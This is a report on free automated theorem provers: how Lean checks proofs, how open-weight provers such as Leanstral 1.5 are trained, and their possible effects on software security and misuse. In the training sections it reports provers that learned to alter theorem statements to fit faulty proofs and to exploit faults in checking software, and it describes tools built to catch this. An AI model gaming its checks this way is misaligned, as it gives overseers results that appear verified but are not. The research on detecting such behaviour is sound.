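# Free automated theorem provers: effects on software security, misuse and AI research

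## What automated provers are and what it means that they are free

An automated prover is an AI system that writes mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. A different and much older kind of software, the proof assistant, does the checking. People or programs give it both a claim and its proof, written in a formal language. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are proof assistants. Lean is the most popular among mathematicians, and the provers of Google DeepMind, ByteDance, Harmonic and Mistral AI all write their proofs in it.

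Until recently, people did this work slowly by hand. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines of Lean. AI translated the proof from ordinary mathematics into Lean, a task known as autoformalization.

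### A small theorem and what the kernel checks

The sum of two even numbers is even. Avigad, de Moura and colleagues, in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, use this fact as a teaching example, and with different names for the variables it looks like this:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) : IsEven (m + n) :=
  match hm, hn with
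  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if there is some k with n = 2 × k. The formal statement runs from the word "theorem" to the second ":=". It assumes two numbers m and n, with evidence hm and hn that each is even, and concludes that m + n is even.

Everything after that is the proof. It unpacks hm into a number j with m = 2 × j, and hn into a number k with n = 2 × k, then gives j + k as the number whose double is m + n. The part that starts with "by" is a tactic, a small program that fills in routine steps. This one replaces m by 2 × j and n by 2 × k, then applies the distributive law (Nat.mul_add in Lean's library), which makes both sides of the equation identical.

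Lean expands this text into a proof term, which gives the rule or earlier theorem behind every step. The kernel, the small core of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs, checks that each rule applies where it is used and that the term proves exactly the stated theorem. Here it checks, among other things, that j + k is a natural number and that the final equation is the one the definition of "even" requires for m + n. If the proof had used j × k instead, the equation would be false for most numbers and no term could pass. The kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, according to *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026), and the rest of Lean only produces terms for it to check.

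This is why nobody has to trust whoever wrote a proof. Naskrecki stresses in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* that a buggy tactic or a language model that produces nonexistent theorem names can waste time, but no component outside the kernel can create a theorem. In December 2025 Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, settled a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for more than 30 years. Terence Tao reviewed the result within days. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Gigante (2026), in *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, that Tao only had to check whether the formal statement matched the conjecture.

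### Where the assurance can fail

The argument requires a correct statement and a sound kernel. A third condition applies when the theorem is about software that someone intends to run.

*The Lean Language Reference*, the official manual, states that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement anyone intended. If the definition above read "∃ k, n = k", every number would count as even. Lean would still accept the theorem under the same name, but the theorem would be worthless. The mistake is easy to spot in a one-line definition, but harder to spot in a statement about a network protocol, which can rest on hundreds of definitions, and harder still when the same AI wrote the statement and the proof.

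The kernel is a program, so it can have a soundness bug, a flaw that lets it accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to make any statement provable, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Such a bug has let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. The main defence is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different programmers, such as nanoda (written in Rust) and lean4lean (written in Lean). A false proof then passes only if it exploits a flaw that all the kernels share.

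The manual distinguishes honest proofs from malicious ones, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class, and recommends checking that class with a tool named comparator. A trusted person writes a "challenge" file containing the theorem statements, with gaps for the proofs, and the untrusted party submits a "solution" file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, confirms that its statements and all the definitions they depend on match the challenge exactly and that it adds no forbidden axioms, then passes the proofs to the kernels. The sandbox is needed because Lean files can run arbitrary code while Lean builds them. An untrusted author cannot get the kernel to accept a false statement but could, without precautions, take over the reader's computer. The check still relies on assumptions listed in the manual, including that the sandbox is secure, Lean's logic is sound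 and the challenge file contains no human error.

The third weak point is the rest of the trusted base, everything else a proof takes for granted. *Trust*, ammkrn's chapter in an online guide to Lean's type checking, separates two cases. A proof about a program as a mathematical object depends on Lean's logic, the kernel and the machine that runs the kernel. A claim about what the compiled program does on a real computer also depends on the Lean compiler, on the C compiler that compiles its output, and on any hand-written replacement code matching its model. Proofs about programs in other languages also depend on a translator. For example, Aeneas translates Rust code into Lean, and if the translation is wrong, the theorem describes a different program. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* makes the more general point that real software involves interactions among languages,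 compilers, operating systems and hardware, and that much of this is difficult to model formally.

### How a program's behaviour becomes a theorem

The same applies to programs. A function in a program takes inputs to outputs, so people can state and prove things about it just as they can about addition. A formal statement of what a program must or must not do is a specification, and proving that the program meets it is formal verification. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) lists an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack among the large systems that people have verified this way. Formal verification was too expensive for most software, and Kleppmann describes it as having been fringe for decades.

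de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives an example from zlib, a compression library that countless other programs contain. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, rewrote it in Lean and proved a theorem which, with its names shortened, comes to this:

```
decompress (compress data level) = ok data
```

The theorem is that, for every sequence of bytes within a size limit and every compression level, decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original. Testing can try millions of files, but the theorem covers all files within the limit. The first version covered only data smaller than one gigabyte, so it gave no guarantee for a two-gigabyte file. De Moura describes this limit as a by-product of the way the AI built its proof, and a later version replaces it with a maximum size set by the caller.

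Specifications differ greatly in strength. "This function never crashes" is useful and often much easier to prove than a stronger specification, but a function that returns zero for every input satisfies it. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), for example, reports a bug in a small Rust library for encoding integers, where an addition overflowed at the largest 64-bit number. The program crashed in debug mode, but in release mode, which users normally run, it continued with corrupted data. A proof that the release build never crashes on that input would have been correct even though the function was wrong.

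"Decompression undoes compression" is a comparatively full specification because it describes what the library is for, but it doesn't cover everything a user might want. A "compressor" that copies its input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only data that the compressor produced, while an attacker can send a decompressor any bytes. Other requirements do not concern outputs. For example, cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because timing differences can leak the key, and de Moura points out that this needs a separate theorem. As one way to get a strong specification, de Moura suggests writing a slow program so simple that it is obviously correct and then proving that the fast program always gives the same result.

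### Solvers and language models

Software that finds proofs without human help is decades older than language models. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and searches for values that make it true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver also handles variables that stand for integers, machine words and the like, by combining general search with special procedures for each domain. To prove a claim, the user gives the solver the claim's negation. If no values satisfy the negation, the claim holds. For example, if the user asks whether any 64-bit number becomes smaller when 1 is added, the solver returns the largest one, which wraps round to zero in the same kind of overflow as in the Rust library.

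De Moura built Z3, one of the leading SMT solvers, at Microsoft before starting Lean there in 2013. As part of Microsoft's bug-finding systems, Z3 caught thousands of defects. But it was too brittle for proofs about whole programs, according to slides from the Lean project (2026), because minor edits to the code broke its proofs. According to Avigad and colleagues, automatic reasoning systems also often give up guaranteed soundness for speed, and can have bugs.

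The deeper limit is that these tools settle only a restricted kind of formula. The zlib theorem concerns data of any length, and its proof needs induction and intermediate lemmas that someone has to think of. A prover built on a language model can attempt such a proof, or anything else that Lean can express. It writes a proof much as it would write code, gets Lean's error messages back and tries again. Developers train provers on this same loop. However, the prover is not guaranteed to reach an answer, and if it stops without a proof, the claim may be true or false. A solver, by contrast, can show that a claim is false by finding values that satisfy its negation, which give the user a counterexample.

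The two kinds of tool work together in practice. Lean's bv_decide tactic passes problems about machine words to a SAT solver, then checks the solver's certificate with verified code. It solves 96% of a standard collection of such problems, compared with 99% for the best stand-alone solver. Users have to trust somewhat more code, including Lean's compiler, because the tactic runs compiled code. A language model that writes Lean can call bv_decide like any other tactic.

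### Three levels of access

"Free" applies at several levels, the first being proof assistants and their libraries. Lean has a permissive open-source licence (Apache 2.0), so anyone may use, change and redistribute it. Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics, is just as open. Hales gives its size as nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code. A proof can cite anything in Mathlib, as the proof about even numbers cites the distributive law, so people and AI systems don't have to start from the axioms.

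Downloadable provers form the second level. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. The training data need not be released with it, and usually is not. Leanstral 1.5, which the French company Mistral AI released in July 2026 under the same licence as Lean, is such a prover. Mistral AI also lets people use Leanstral over the internet without charge. It could shut down that service, but it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded or see what they do with them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists both facts, along with ease of modification, among the properties that distinguish open models. It adds that the expertise required and the cost of computing can still prevent people from using them. Leanstral's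 licence is free, but running it costs about $4 per problem on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition.

The third level consists of systems that outsiders can use only through the developer, or not at all. Most frontier models, the strongest general-purpose AI systems, belong here, as do some specialised provers, such as the closed-source Aleph Prover. The developer can charge for access, refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model.

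These levels are easy to confuse because a proof written at the third can be checked at the first. Claude, a closed model, wrote the zlib proof. The proof is public and anyone with Lean can verify it at no charge, but the ability to produce the next one is not public. De Moura takes the zlib case to show that verifying software no longer requires a specially trained prover. That may be so, but the case is evidence about a closed frontier model and doesn't show how much a person with only free tools could have done.

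### Marginal risk and the three questions

The same caution applies to harm. The possibility that someone could misuse a free prover shows little by itself, since people can misuse web search and compilers too. Kapoor and colleagues propose assessing marginal risk, the harm a tool makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out their method in six steps: specify the threat, analyse the risk that exists without open models, analyse the existing defences, present evidence of the added risk, judge how hard that added risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions and uncertainties.

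Suppose an attacker is looking for an exploitable overflow in a popular library. Even without a free prover, the attacker has Z3, fuzzers (programs that bombard software with unusual inputs) and whatever frontier models are on sale. The maintainers have the same tools and can patch what they find. A free prover adds risk only to the extent that it finds bugs the other tools would miss, or finds bugs more cheaply or with less chance of detection. The lower chance of detection could matter even if the prover is weaker than a paid model, since nobody monitors its use. The comparison should include only tools the attacker can use, so a frontier model that its developer withholds does not reduce the risk a free prover adds.

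Kapoor and colleagues surveyed the research in early 2024 and found that most studies of misuse had not clearly measured marginal risk. Strong free provers did not yet exist, so the survey offers a way to assess them but no findings about them. The same method applies to benefits. If a maintainer could have found a bug with Z3 or a cheap subscription, the free prover added little.

This report covers three questions about free provers: whether they make software more secure by bringing formal verification within reach of people who could never afford it, whether they help attackers find flaws in software or break encryption, and whether they speed up AI research. Each answer depends on which system did the work and whether a prover that anyone can download could have done it instead.

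## How open-weight provers are trained

A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far, drawing one, and repeating. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities. Developers train a prover so that Lean often accepts the proofs it writes for formal statements. Most start from a general-purpose open-weight model that can already write some Lean. They then need a large supply of formal statements, correct proofs for some of them, and a way for the model to learn from further attempts, which Lean can check without human help.

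### Formal statements from libraries and competitions

Mathlib is a natural starting point for training, because people wrote its proofs and Lean has checked them. But it is small for this purpose, and its contributors often packed several steps into one line. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a tool that splits such lines into single steps and reruns each converted proof to confirm that it still works. The tool produced 92,927 proofs with about 287,000 steps. The prover trained first on 10 billion tokens of general text about mathematics and code, then on these proofs.

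Problems in ordinary language are far more plentiful, and AI can translate them into Lean. One example comes from Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*. The original problem asks for the smallest prime p such that p² + 144 is a perfect square. Lean can only check a claim, so the translation has to include the answer, which is 5. Slightly rewritten, the formal statement is:

```
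theorem smallest_prime :
  Nat.Prime 5 ∧ IsSquare (5^2 + 144) ∧
  ∀ q, Nat.Prime q → q < 5 → ¬ IsSquare (q^2 + 144)
```

The statement is that 5 is prime, that 5² + 144 is a square (13²), and that no smaller prime has this property. The translator supplies only the statement, and the prover has to find the proof.

Developers now assemble training data on a large scale. *OProver* (2026) describes a corpus of about 1.5 million Lean statements and 5 million checked proofs. Some of the statements come from public Lean collections, and a model translated others from mathematical text on the web and in code repositories. This translation, called autoformalization, can take more computing than the training that follows. Kripner and Straka report that Google DeepMind spent 100,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is a day of work by one of Google's AI chips) on autoformalization for its closed prover AlphaProof,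 and 80,000 on reinforcement learning. Smaller teams avoid this step by downloading statements that others have translated. NanoProof, for example, used 96,967 statements from the public NuminaMath-LEAN collection.

### Removing bad statements

A translation error can turn a true claim into a false one, which no prover can prove however many attempts it makes. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, drew 5,000 problems from a public autoformalized collection and asked GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model, which ones a translation error had made impossible to prove. They removed about a third and kept 3,323. The filter is a language model, so it probably discarded some good statements and kept some bad ones.

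Leang and colleagues instead had a model translate each formal statement back into ordinary language, compared the result with the original problem, and discarded the statement if the two disagreed. They also removed training problems that resembled the benchmark problems in wording, logical structure or proof outline, because the prover could otherwise score well by reproducing answers from its training data.

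A mistranslation matters less in training than in program verification. If the prover proves the altered statement, the proof is still correct and the prover can learn from it. The main drawback is that many such statements are trivial.

### Supervised training on checked proofs

The next step is to find proofs for the statements and train the model to imitate them. Leang and colleagues started with 852,641 translated problems and had an existing open-weight prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, attempt each one twice. Lean accepted a proof for 239,824 of the problems, or 28%.

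The team also gave failed proofs, along with Lean's error messages, to two general-purpose models. The messages show where a proof broke down, for example at an equation that a tactic could not simplify, and the models wrote easier problems about that step. After near-duplicates were removed, 331,069 new problems remained, and 79% of them ended up with a checked proof. A third batch, made up of variants of competition problems, added 338,683 proofs. The total was a little over 800,000 checked items.

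Supervised training then raises the probability that the model gives to each checked proof. Writing π for the model's probabilities, it increases

```
log π(proof | statement) = Σ_t log π(token t | statement, tokens before t)
```

which is the sum, over all tokens in the proof, of the log-probability of the correct next token. Leang and colleagues trained on the easy problems first, then on the medium and hard ones. To save memory, they adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model (a method known as LoRA) and limited each example to 8,192 tokens. Most examples contained the reasoning that led to the proof as well as the proof itself. If the two together were too long, the team dropped the reasoning, and if the proof alone was too long, they dropped the example.

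### Expert iteration

Imitation needs proofs that someone or something has already found. In expert iteration, the model produces its own:

1. The model makes several attempts at each statement.
2. Lean checks them.
3. The accepted proofs join the training data.
4. The model trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle starts again.

After each round, the model can usually prove a few statements it couldn't prove before, and those proofs help with the next round. The OProver corpus grows this way, and it also includes failed attempts with the repairs that fixed them. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a version of this method for an open model with 560 billion parameters, using Lean-based tools to check the examples.

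A proof that Lean accepts can still be a bad example to imitate. Kripner and Straka give an example in which NanoProof took 30 steps to prove an identity about complex numbers, and most of those steps only rearranged terms. Their program tries deleting each step in turn and checks whether the proof still works. It cut this proof to three steps, and in a typical run it could shorten 59% of the proofs that had more than one step. Only the short versions went into the training data.

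Expert iteration is closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Let the reward R be 1 if Lean accepts a proof and 0 if not. The model's expected reward on a statement is the sum of π(proof) × R(proof) over all possible proofs, which is simply its chance of success. A standard calculation gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

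```
gradient of expected reward = average over attempts of  R × gradient of log π(attempt)
```

Failed attempts have R = 0 and add nothing to the gradient, so it equals the gradient for supervised training on the accepted proofs. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm that follows this gradient, therefore works much like expert iteration, but it needs fresh attempts each time, while expert iteration can reuse old ones.

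### Rewards relative to a group

Dropping the failures wastes information, because they show the model what to avoid. A widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) uses them by comparing attempts at the same statement. The model makes a group of attempts, and each one receives an advantage:

```
advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group
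```

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 succeed. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. In general, if a fraction p of the attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)).

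| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect on training. If all 8 attempts fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator is 0 for each attempt. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. The model learns nothing from such a group, although generating and checking it takes as much computation as any other.

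Developers therefore choose problems near the edge of the model's ability. Leang and colleagues had their model try each problem 8 times and used only the problems it solved 1 to 5 times. ByteDance similarly removed problems that an earlier version of its closed prover solved too often or never, according to *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025). During reinforcement learning, the ByteDance prover's success rate on its training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and its average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

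Leang and colleagues, however, found only modest gains from reinforcement learning. They attribute this partly to their supervised data, which was good enough to leave little for reinforcement learning to add, and partly to the feedback, because a single yes or no for a whole proof gives the model little information to learn from.

### CISPO, the variant behind Leanstral 1.5

Mistral AI trained Leanstral 1.5 with CISPO (clipped importance-sampling policy optimization). MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, introduced CISPO in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) for a general-purpose model.

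CISPO addresses a side effect of reusing attempts. Generating them is slow, so developers often make several updates to the model from one batch, 16 in MiniMax's case. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts. The algorithm corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

```
r = probability of the token now / probability when the model wrote it
```

Large values of the ratio r can make training unstable, so GRPO, like the older method PPO, limits them. It maximises the smaller of r × A and clip(r) × A, where A is the advantage and clip(r) forces r into a range such as 0.8 to 1.2.

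For example, a token in a successful attempt with A = 1.73 might have had a probability of 1% when the model wrote it and 1.5% after one update, so r = 1.5. The smaller of the two values is the clipped one, 1.2 × 1.73. This value doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so its gradient is zero and the token drops out of all further updates from that batch. This rarely happens to common tokens, because a token with a probability of 90% can reach at most 100%, a ratio of 1.11. The limit mainly affects rare tokens, and MiniMax found that these included words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", at which the model reconsiders its reasoning. The name of a seldom-used lemma in a proof could be affected in the same way.

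CISPO limits the ratio but keeps the token. Its update for each token is

```
min(r, 1 + ε) × A × gradient of log π(token)
```

where ε sets the upper limit and the algorithm treats the first factor as a fixed weight. In the example, the token would still become more likely, with a weight of 1.2 instead of 1.5. MiniMax set no effective lower limit on the ratio, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) makes this explicit with a lower bound of zero. In MiniMax's test on competition mathematics in ordinary language, CISPO needed half as many training steps as a competing method to reach the same score.

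The evidence for CISPO is less favourable in Lean. Bailey and colleagues compared three methods on their 3,323 problems, making 8 attempts at each problem per round and tuning the learning rate separately for each method. A form of REINFORCE that trained only on problems with a success rate of 50% or less did best, followed closely by expert iteration. CISPO did worst because the model's attempts lost their variety. Nearly identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together, and when they do, the advantages are zero. The test used a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had a lot of reinforcement learning on Lean, so the result may not apply to Leanstral. Mistral AI has published no comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Leanstral's performance is due to CISPO.

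### Subgoals and self-correction in the provers of 2025

Three open-weight provers from 2025 introduced or popularised much of what later teams built on. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, appeared in April 2025 with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. Its main idea was to split a theorem into subgoals. A large general-purpose model wrote a plan in which Lean's placeholder "sorry" stood for each missing proof. For the theorem about primes, such a plan could look like this:

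```
have h1 : Nat.Prime 5 := sorry
have h2 : IsSquare (5^2 + 144) := sorry
have h3 : ∀ q, Nat.Prime q → q < 5 → ¬ IsSquare (q^2 + 144) := sorry
exact ⟨h1, h2, h3⟩
```

After a theorem was split into three parts, Lean could confirm that it followed from them before any part was proved. A smaller prover then worked on each part separately, and the assembled proofs became training data. This helps with hard theorems, where attempts at the whole proof almost never succeed and so rarely earn a reward, but the prover may be able to prove the parts.

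Seed-Prover 1.5 has a separate model that writes proof plans. ByteDance rewarded this model only if its plan had at least three lemmas, Lean accepted the plan's structure, and a language model acting as judge scored it highly. The plan failed automatically if another model, working in ordinary language, found that a lemma was false, because one false lemma makes a plan useless.

Kimina-Prover, also from April 2025, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before writing a complete proof. Its developers released small and large versions of the model, along with the NuminaMath-LEAN collection.

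Goedel-Prover-V2 followed in the summer and used self-correction, in which the prover receives Lean's error messages, revises its proof and submits it again. This works well for slips such as a wrong lemma name, but Leang and colleagues show a problem from the 1966 Putnam competition where it didn't. The first attempt had a flawed plan, and the revision changed the details but kept the plan. A prover that started afresh found a proof.

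Revising also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process all the earlier text for each new token, and each round of revision adds to that text. Writing *a* tokens after a context of *m* tokens takes roughly *m* × *a* + *a*(*a* + 1)/2 units of work. By this measure, Leang and colleagues estimate that 184 attempts by Goedel-Prover-V2, each with up to two revisions, take slightly more computation than 1,024 fresh attempts by their own prover. With these numbers of attempts, the two provers solved 86 and 88 PutnamBench problems. Fresh attempts can therefore compete with revision, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either because the provers are different models.

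### Learning from problems that the model cannot solve

Group-relative rewards give no training signal on problems where every attempt fails, yet a prover must learn to solve these problems to get better. Two lines of work from 2026 try to extract a signal from them.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, reward individual proof steps, called tactics. When a proof fails, Lean reports which step caused an error. Every step of a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the steps before the first error score d₁, and the step with the error and all later steps score d₂. Later steps count as failures even if Lean reports no error in them, because they continue from a broken proof. For example, if a five-step proof fails at step three, its steps score d₁, d₁, d₂, d₂, d₂.

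The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each step's score and adds the result to the ordinary advantage at the step's first token only. In the example with 2 successes out of 8, most tokens of a successful proof keep their advantage of 1.73, and the first token of each step gets 1.73 + (1 − 0.25) = 2.48. If all 8 attempts fail, the ordinary advantage and the mean are both zero, but d₁ and d₂ remain, so the formula still separates valid steps from invalid ones on a problem the model has never solved.

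The weakness of this scheme is that it scores valid steps as correct even when they are useless. It would have done so for most of the 30 steps in NanoProof's long proof. The measured gains are small. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, one model's success rate with 32 attempts rose from 55.9% to 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

Bailey and colleagues instead generate easier problems. They start with three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The "Solver" attempts proofs. For each problem the Solver has not yet solved, the "Conjecturer" writes a related but simpler one, and the "Guide" scores how relevant and clearly stated the new problem is. The Conjecturer's reward is (1 − the Solver's success rate) × the Guide's score. The reward is zero if the Solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of the batch.

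The Guide was necessary because, without it, the Conjecturer drifted towards long, contrived statements, more than 80% of which ended in a chain of alternatives ("A or B or C"). The team estimates that, with the Guide, the method would eventually solve about 7% more of the problems than their best ordinary reinforcement learning would. After 200 rounds and 6.3 million generated texts, the 7-billion-parameter Solver had solved more of the 3,323 problems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with four attempts at each. But the Solver had trained on those same problems, so the result is little evidence of how it would do on new ones.

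### Leanstral's two training environments

Leanstral 1.5 went through further pretraining on selected data ("mid-training"), then supervised training, then reinforcement learning with CISPO in two environments.

In the first environment, the model receives a statement and must prove or disprove it. It submits a proof, reads Lean's response and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of budget. Training therefore includes self-correction. Some mistranslated problems are also useful, because the model can earn a reward for disproving a false statement.

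The second environment resembles a programmer's computer. The model can edit files, run commands and query Lean's language server, which supplies information to code editors, to see which goals remain unproved. Its tasks include finishing partial proofs in a repository and adding the lemmas they need. When the work exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once, the model condenses the earlier part and continues.

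A model that can edit files could also edit the theorem it is meant to prove. To catch this, a modified version of a tool named SafeVerify checks the result at the end of each task against a list of target theorems, much as comparator does for untrusted proofs. When Leang and colleagues trained a model and checked only that its proofs compiled, it learned to change the theorem statement to suit a faulty proof. A prover can also learn to exploit faults in the checking software, as NanoProof did with an interface to Lean.

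### Training on unchecked proofs

Checking millions of proof attempts can also delay training. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether Lean will accept a proof, with about 88% accuracy. Combining its predictions with the Lean checks that had finished shortened each GRPO step by about 31% and barely changed how often the trained prover succeeded on its first attempt.

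Leang and colleagues went further and skipped the checks for a large part of their training data. They had a general-purpose model rewrite each of their checked items in five ways: as a simpler statement, a more general one, a lemma that would help prove it, a single step of the proof, and a reformulation. Their prover then wrote one proof for each new statement. They kept each proof that referred to the right statement, without running Lean to check it. These proofs and the checked ones from the reinforcement learning stage made up a corpus of about 2 million items for a final round of supervised training.

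In a random sample of 2,000 of these items, 87.8% passed when checked with Lean. If that rate holds for the whole corpus, roughly 240,000 of its proofs are wrong. The smaller of the two provers still improved from 79% to 86% on MiniF2F. The experiment did not include a version trained on the same number of checked proofs, so it shows that unchecked proofs can help but not whether they help as much as checked ones. Lean's kernel still checks whatever the finished prover writes, so the wrong training proofs can only make the prover fail more often.

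### Who could build a prover

NanoProof, a model with 1 billion parameters, is the best-documented case. Kripner and Straka, at Charles University in Prague, trained it from scratch. Supervised training took 16.3 hours on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, and reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four AMD MI250 accelerators, plus two ordinary computing nodes to run Lean. The total was about 245 accelerator-hours. For its own reinforcement learning run, MiniMax reported a rental cost of $0.53 million for 512 GPUs over three weeks, or about $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, NanoProof's final run would cost around $500, not counting earlier experiments, the Lean nodes and the evaluation.

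The saving comes partly from NanoProof's design. The prover writes one step at a time, and Lean returns the exact goals that remain after each step, so a small model doesn't have to keep track of them. When a step splits a goal into several, the prover can work on each separately. Its reward is minus the depth of the finished proof, which favours short proofs. The small budget results in a weak prover, which solves about half of MiniF2F and is not strong enough for PutnamBench.

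| Prover | Parameters | Published training hardware | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | 1 billion | 4 A100s for 16.3 hours, then 4 MI250s for 45 hours | Weights, data and code |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 and 32 billion | None | Weights and data |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 119 billion | None | Weights |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 and 671 billion | None | Weights |
| AlphaProof | Not open | About 180,000 TPU-days, including autoformalization | Neither data nor code |

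Stronger provers cost much more to train, but other developers have usually paid most of that cost by training the underlying models. Pythagoras-Prover, from a group of universities led by Imperial College London and Edinburgh, builds on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The group also used other teams' models to translate problems, write proofs and simplify failures. Kripner and Straka estimate that pretraining one such base model with 7 billion parameters took at least 7.6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as their entire project. Making a small change to an existing prover takes little data. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses 5,000 examples and 200 steps of GRPO to adapt small versions of Kimina-Prover and Pythagoras-Prover to a new kind of task.

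According to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, the model's download page, Leanstral belongs to the company's Mistral Small 4 family and builds on an earlier Leanstral. It has 119 billion parameters but uses only 6.5 billion of them for each token, and the suggested setup divides it among four GPUs. Mistral AI describes the release as fully open source. It includes the weights and a benchmark but not the training data or code, so outsiders can train Leanstral further but cannot repeat its original training. The company has not stated how much data or computing it used.

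The developers of Pythagoras-Prover released its training data along with the models, which they trained with publicly available software. This is an exception to Kripner and Straka's claim that developers of the stronger open-weight provers release neither their training data nor their pipeline. On this evidence, a university group can build a capable prover if it starts from weights that a large company has released, but no published case shows a small group reaching Leanstral's level by training alone.

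Someone who wants a strong free prover may not need to train a model, because they can download a general-purpose one and write the software around it. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) describes such a system, built around the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The system drafts a plan of definitions and lemmas, tries to prove the lemmas in parallel using Lean, and revises the whole plan when some of them fail. It solves about three quarters of PutnamBench, and slightly more problems than Leanstral if it also receives proofs in ordinary language.

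## What a free prover can do: Leanstral 1.5

Leanstral 1.5 was the strongest specialised prover that anyone could download when Mistral AI released it on 2 July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks and catches real bugs*, only the closed Aleph Prover beat it on PutnamBench. By November, free software built around a general-purpose model had overtaken Leanstral. It is still the best place to start, because Mistral AI published its results on several kinds of task and at several budgets.

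### What running it requires

Leanstral activates four of its 128 "experts", or blocks of parameters, for each token, but the computer has to hold all 119 billion parameters in memory. The published weights take up one byte each, according to *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B BF16* by sahilchachra, a user who converted them to another format. The weights alone therefore need roughly 119 gigabytes. Mistral AI recommends using four GPUs and limiting the model to 200,000 tokens of text at once.

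A university or small company can rent a four-GPU server, but few hobbyists own one. Another user, mvid, offers *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B MLX 4bit*, a copy compressed to four bits per parameter in a format for Apple computers. At about 60 gigabytes, it would fit on a high-end desktop, though compression usually reduces accuracy somewhat. People without such hardware can use Mistral AI's free service, but the company then receives whatever they send.

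### The benchmarks and pass@k

Mistral AI reports results on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Contents | Leanstral 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | Textbook and competition problems, up to olympiad level (244 in the test set) | 100% |
| PutnamBench | 672 problems from a university competition | 587 solved (87%) |
| FATE-H | 100 algebra problems at the level of honours exams or graduate courses | 87% |
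| FATE-X | 100 algebra problems at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond | 34% |
| FLTEval | Contributions to a public project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem | 28.9% with one attempt, 43.2% with eight |

The PutnamBench result also allows eight attempts per problem. Researchers write this as pass@8, and in general pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the prover has a chance p of solving a given problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

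```
pass@k = average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

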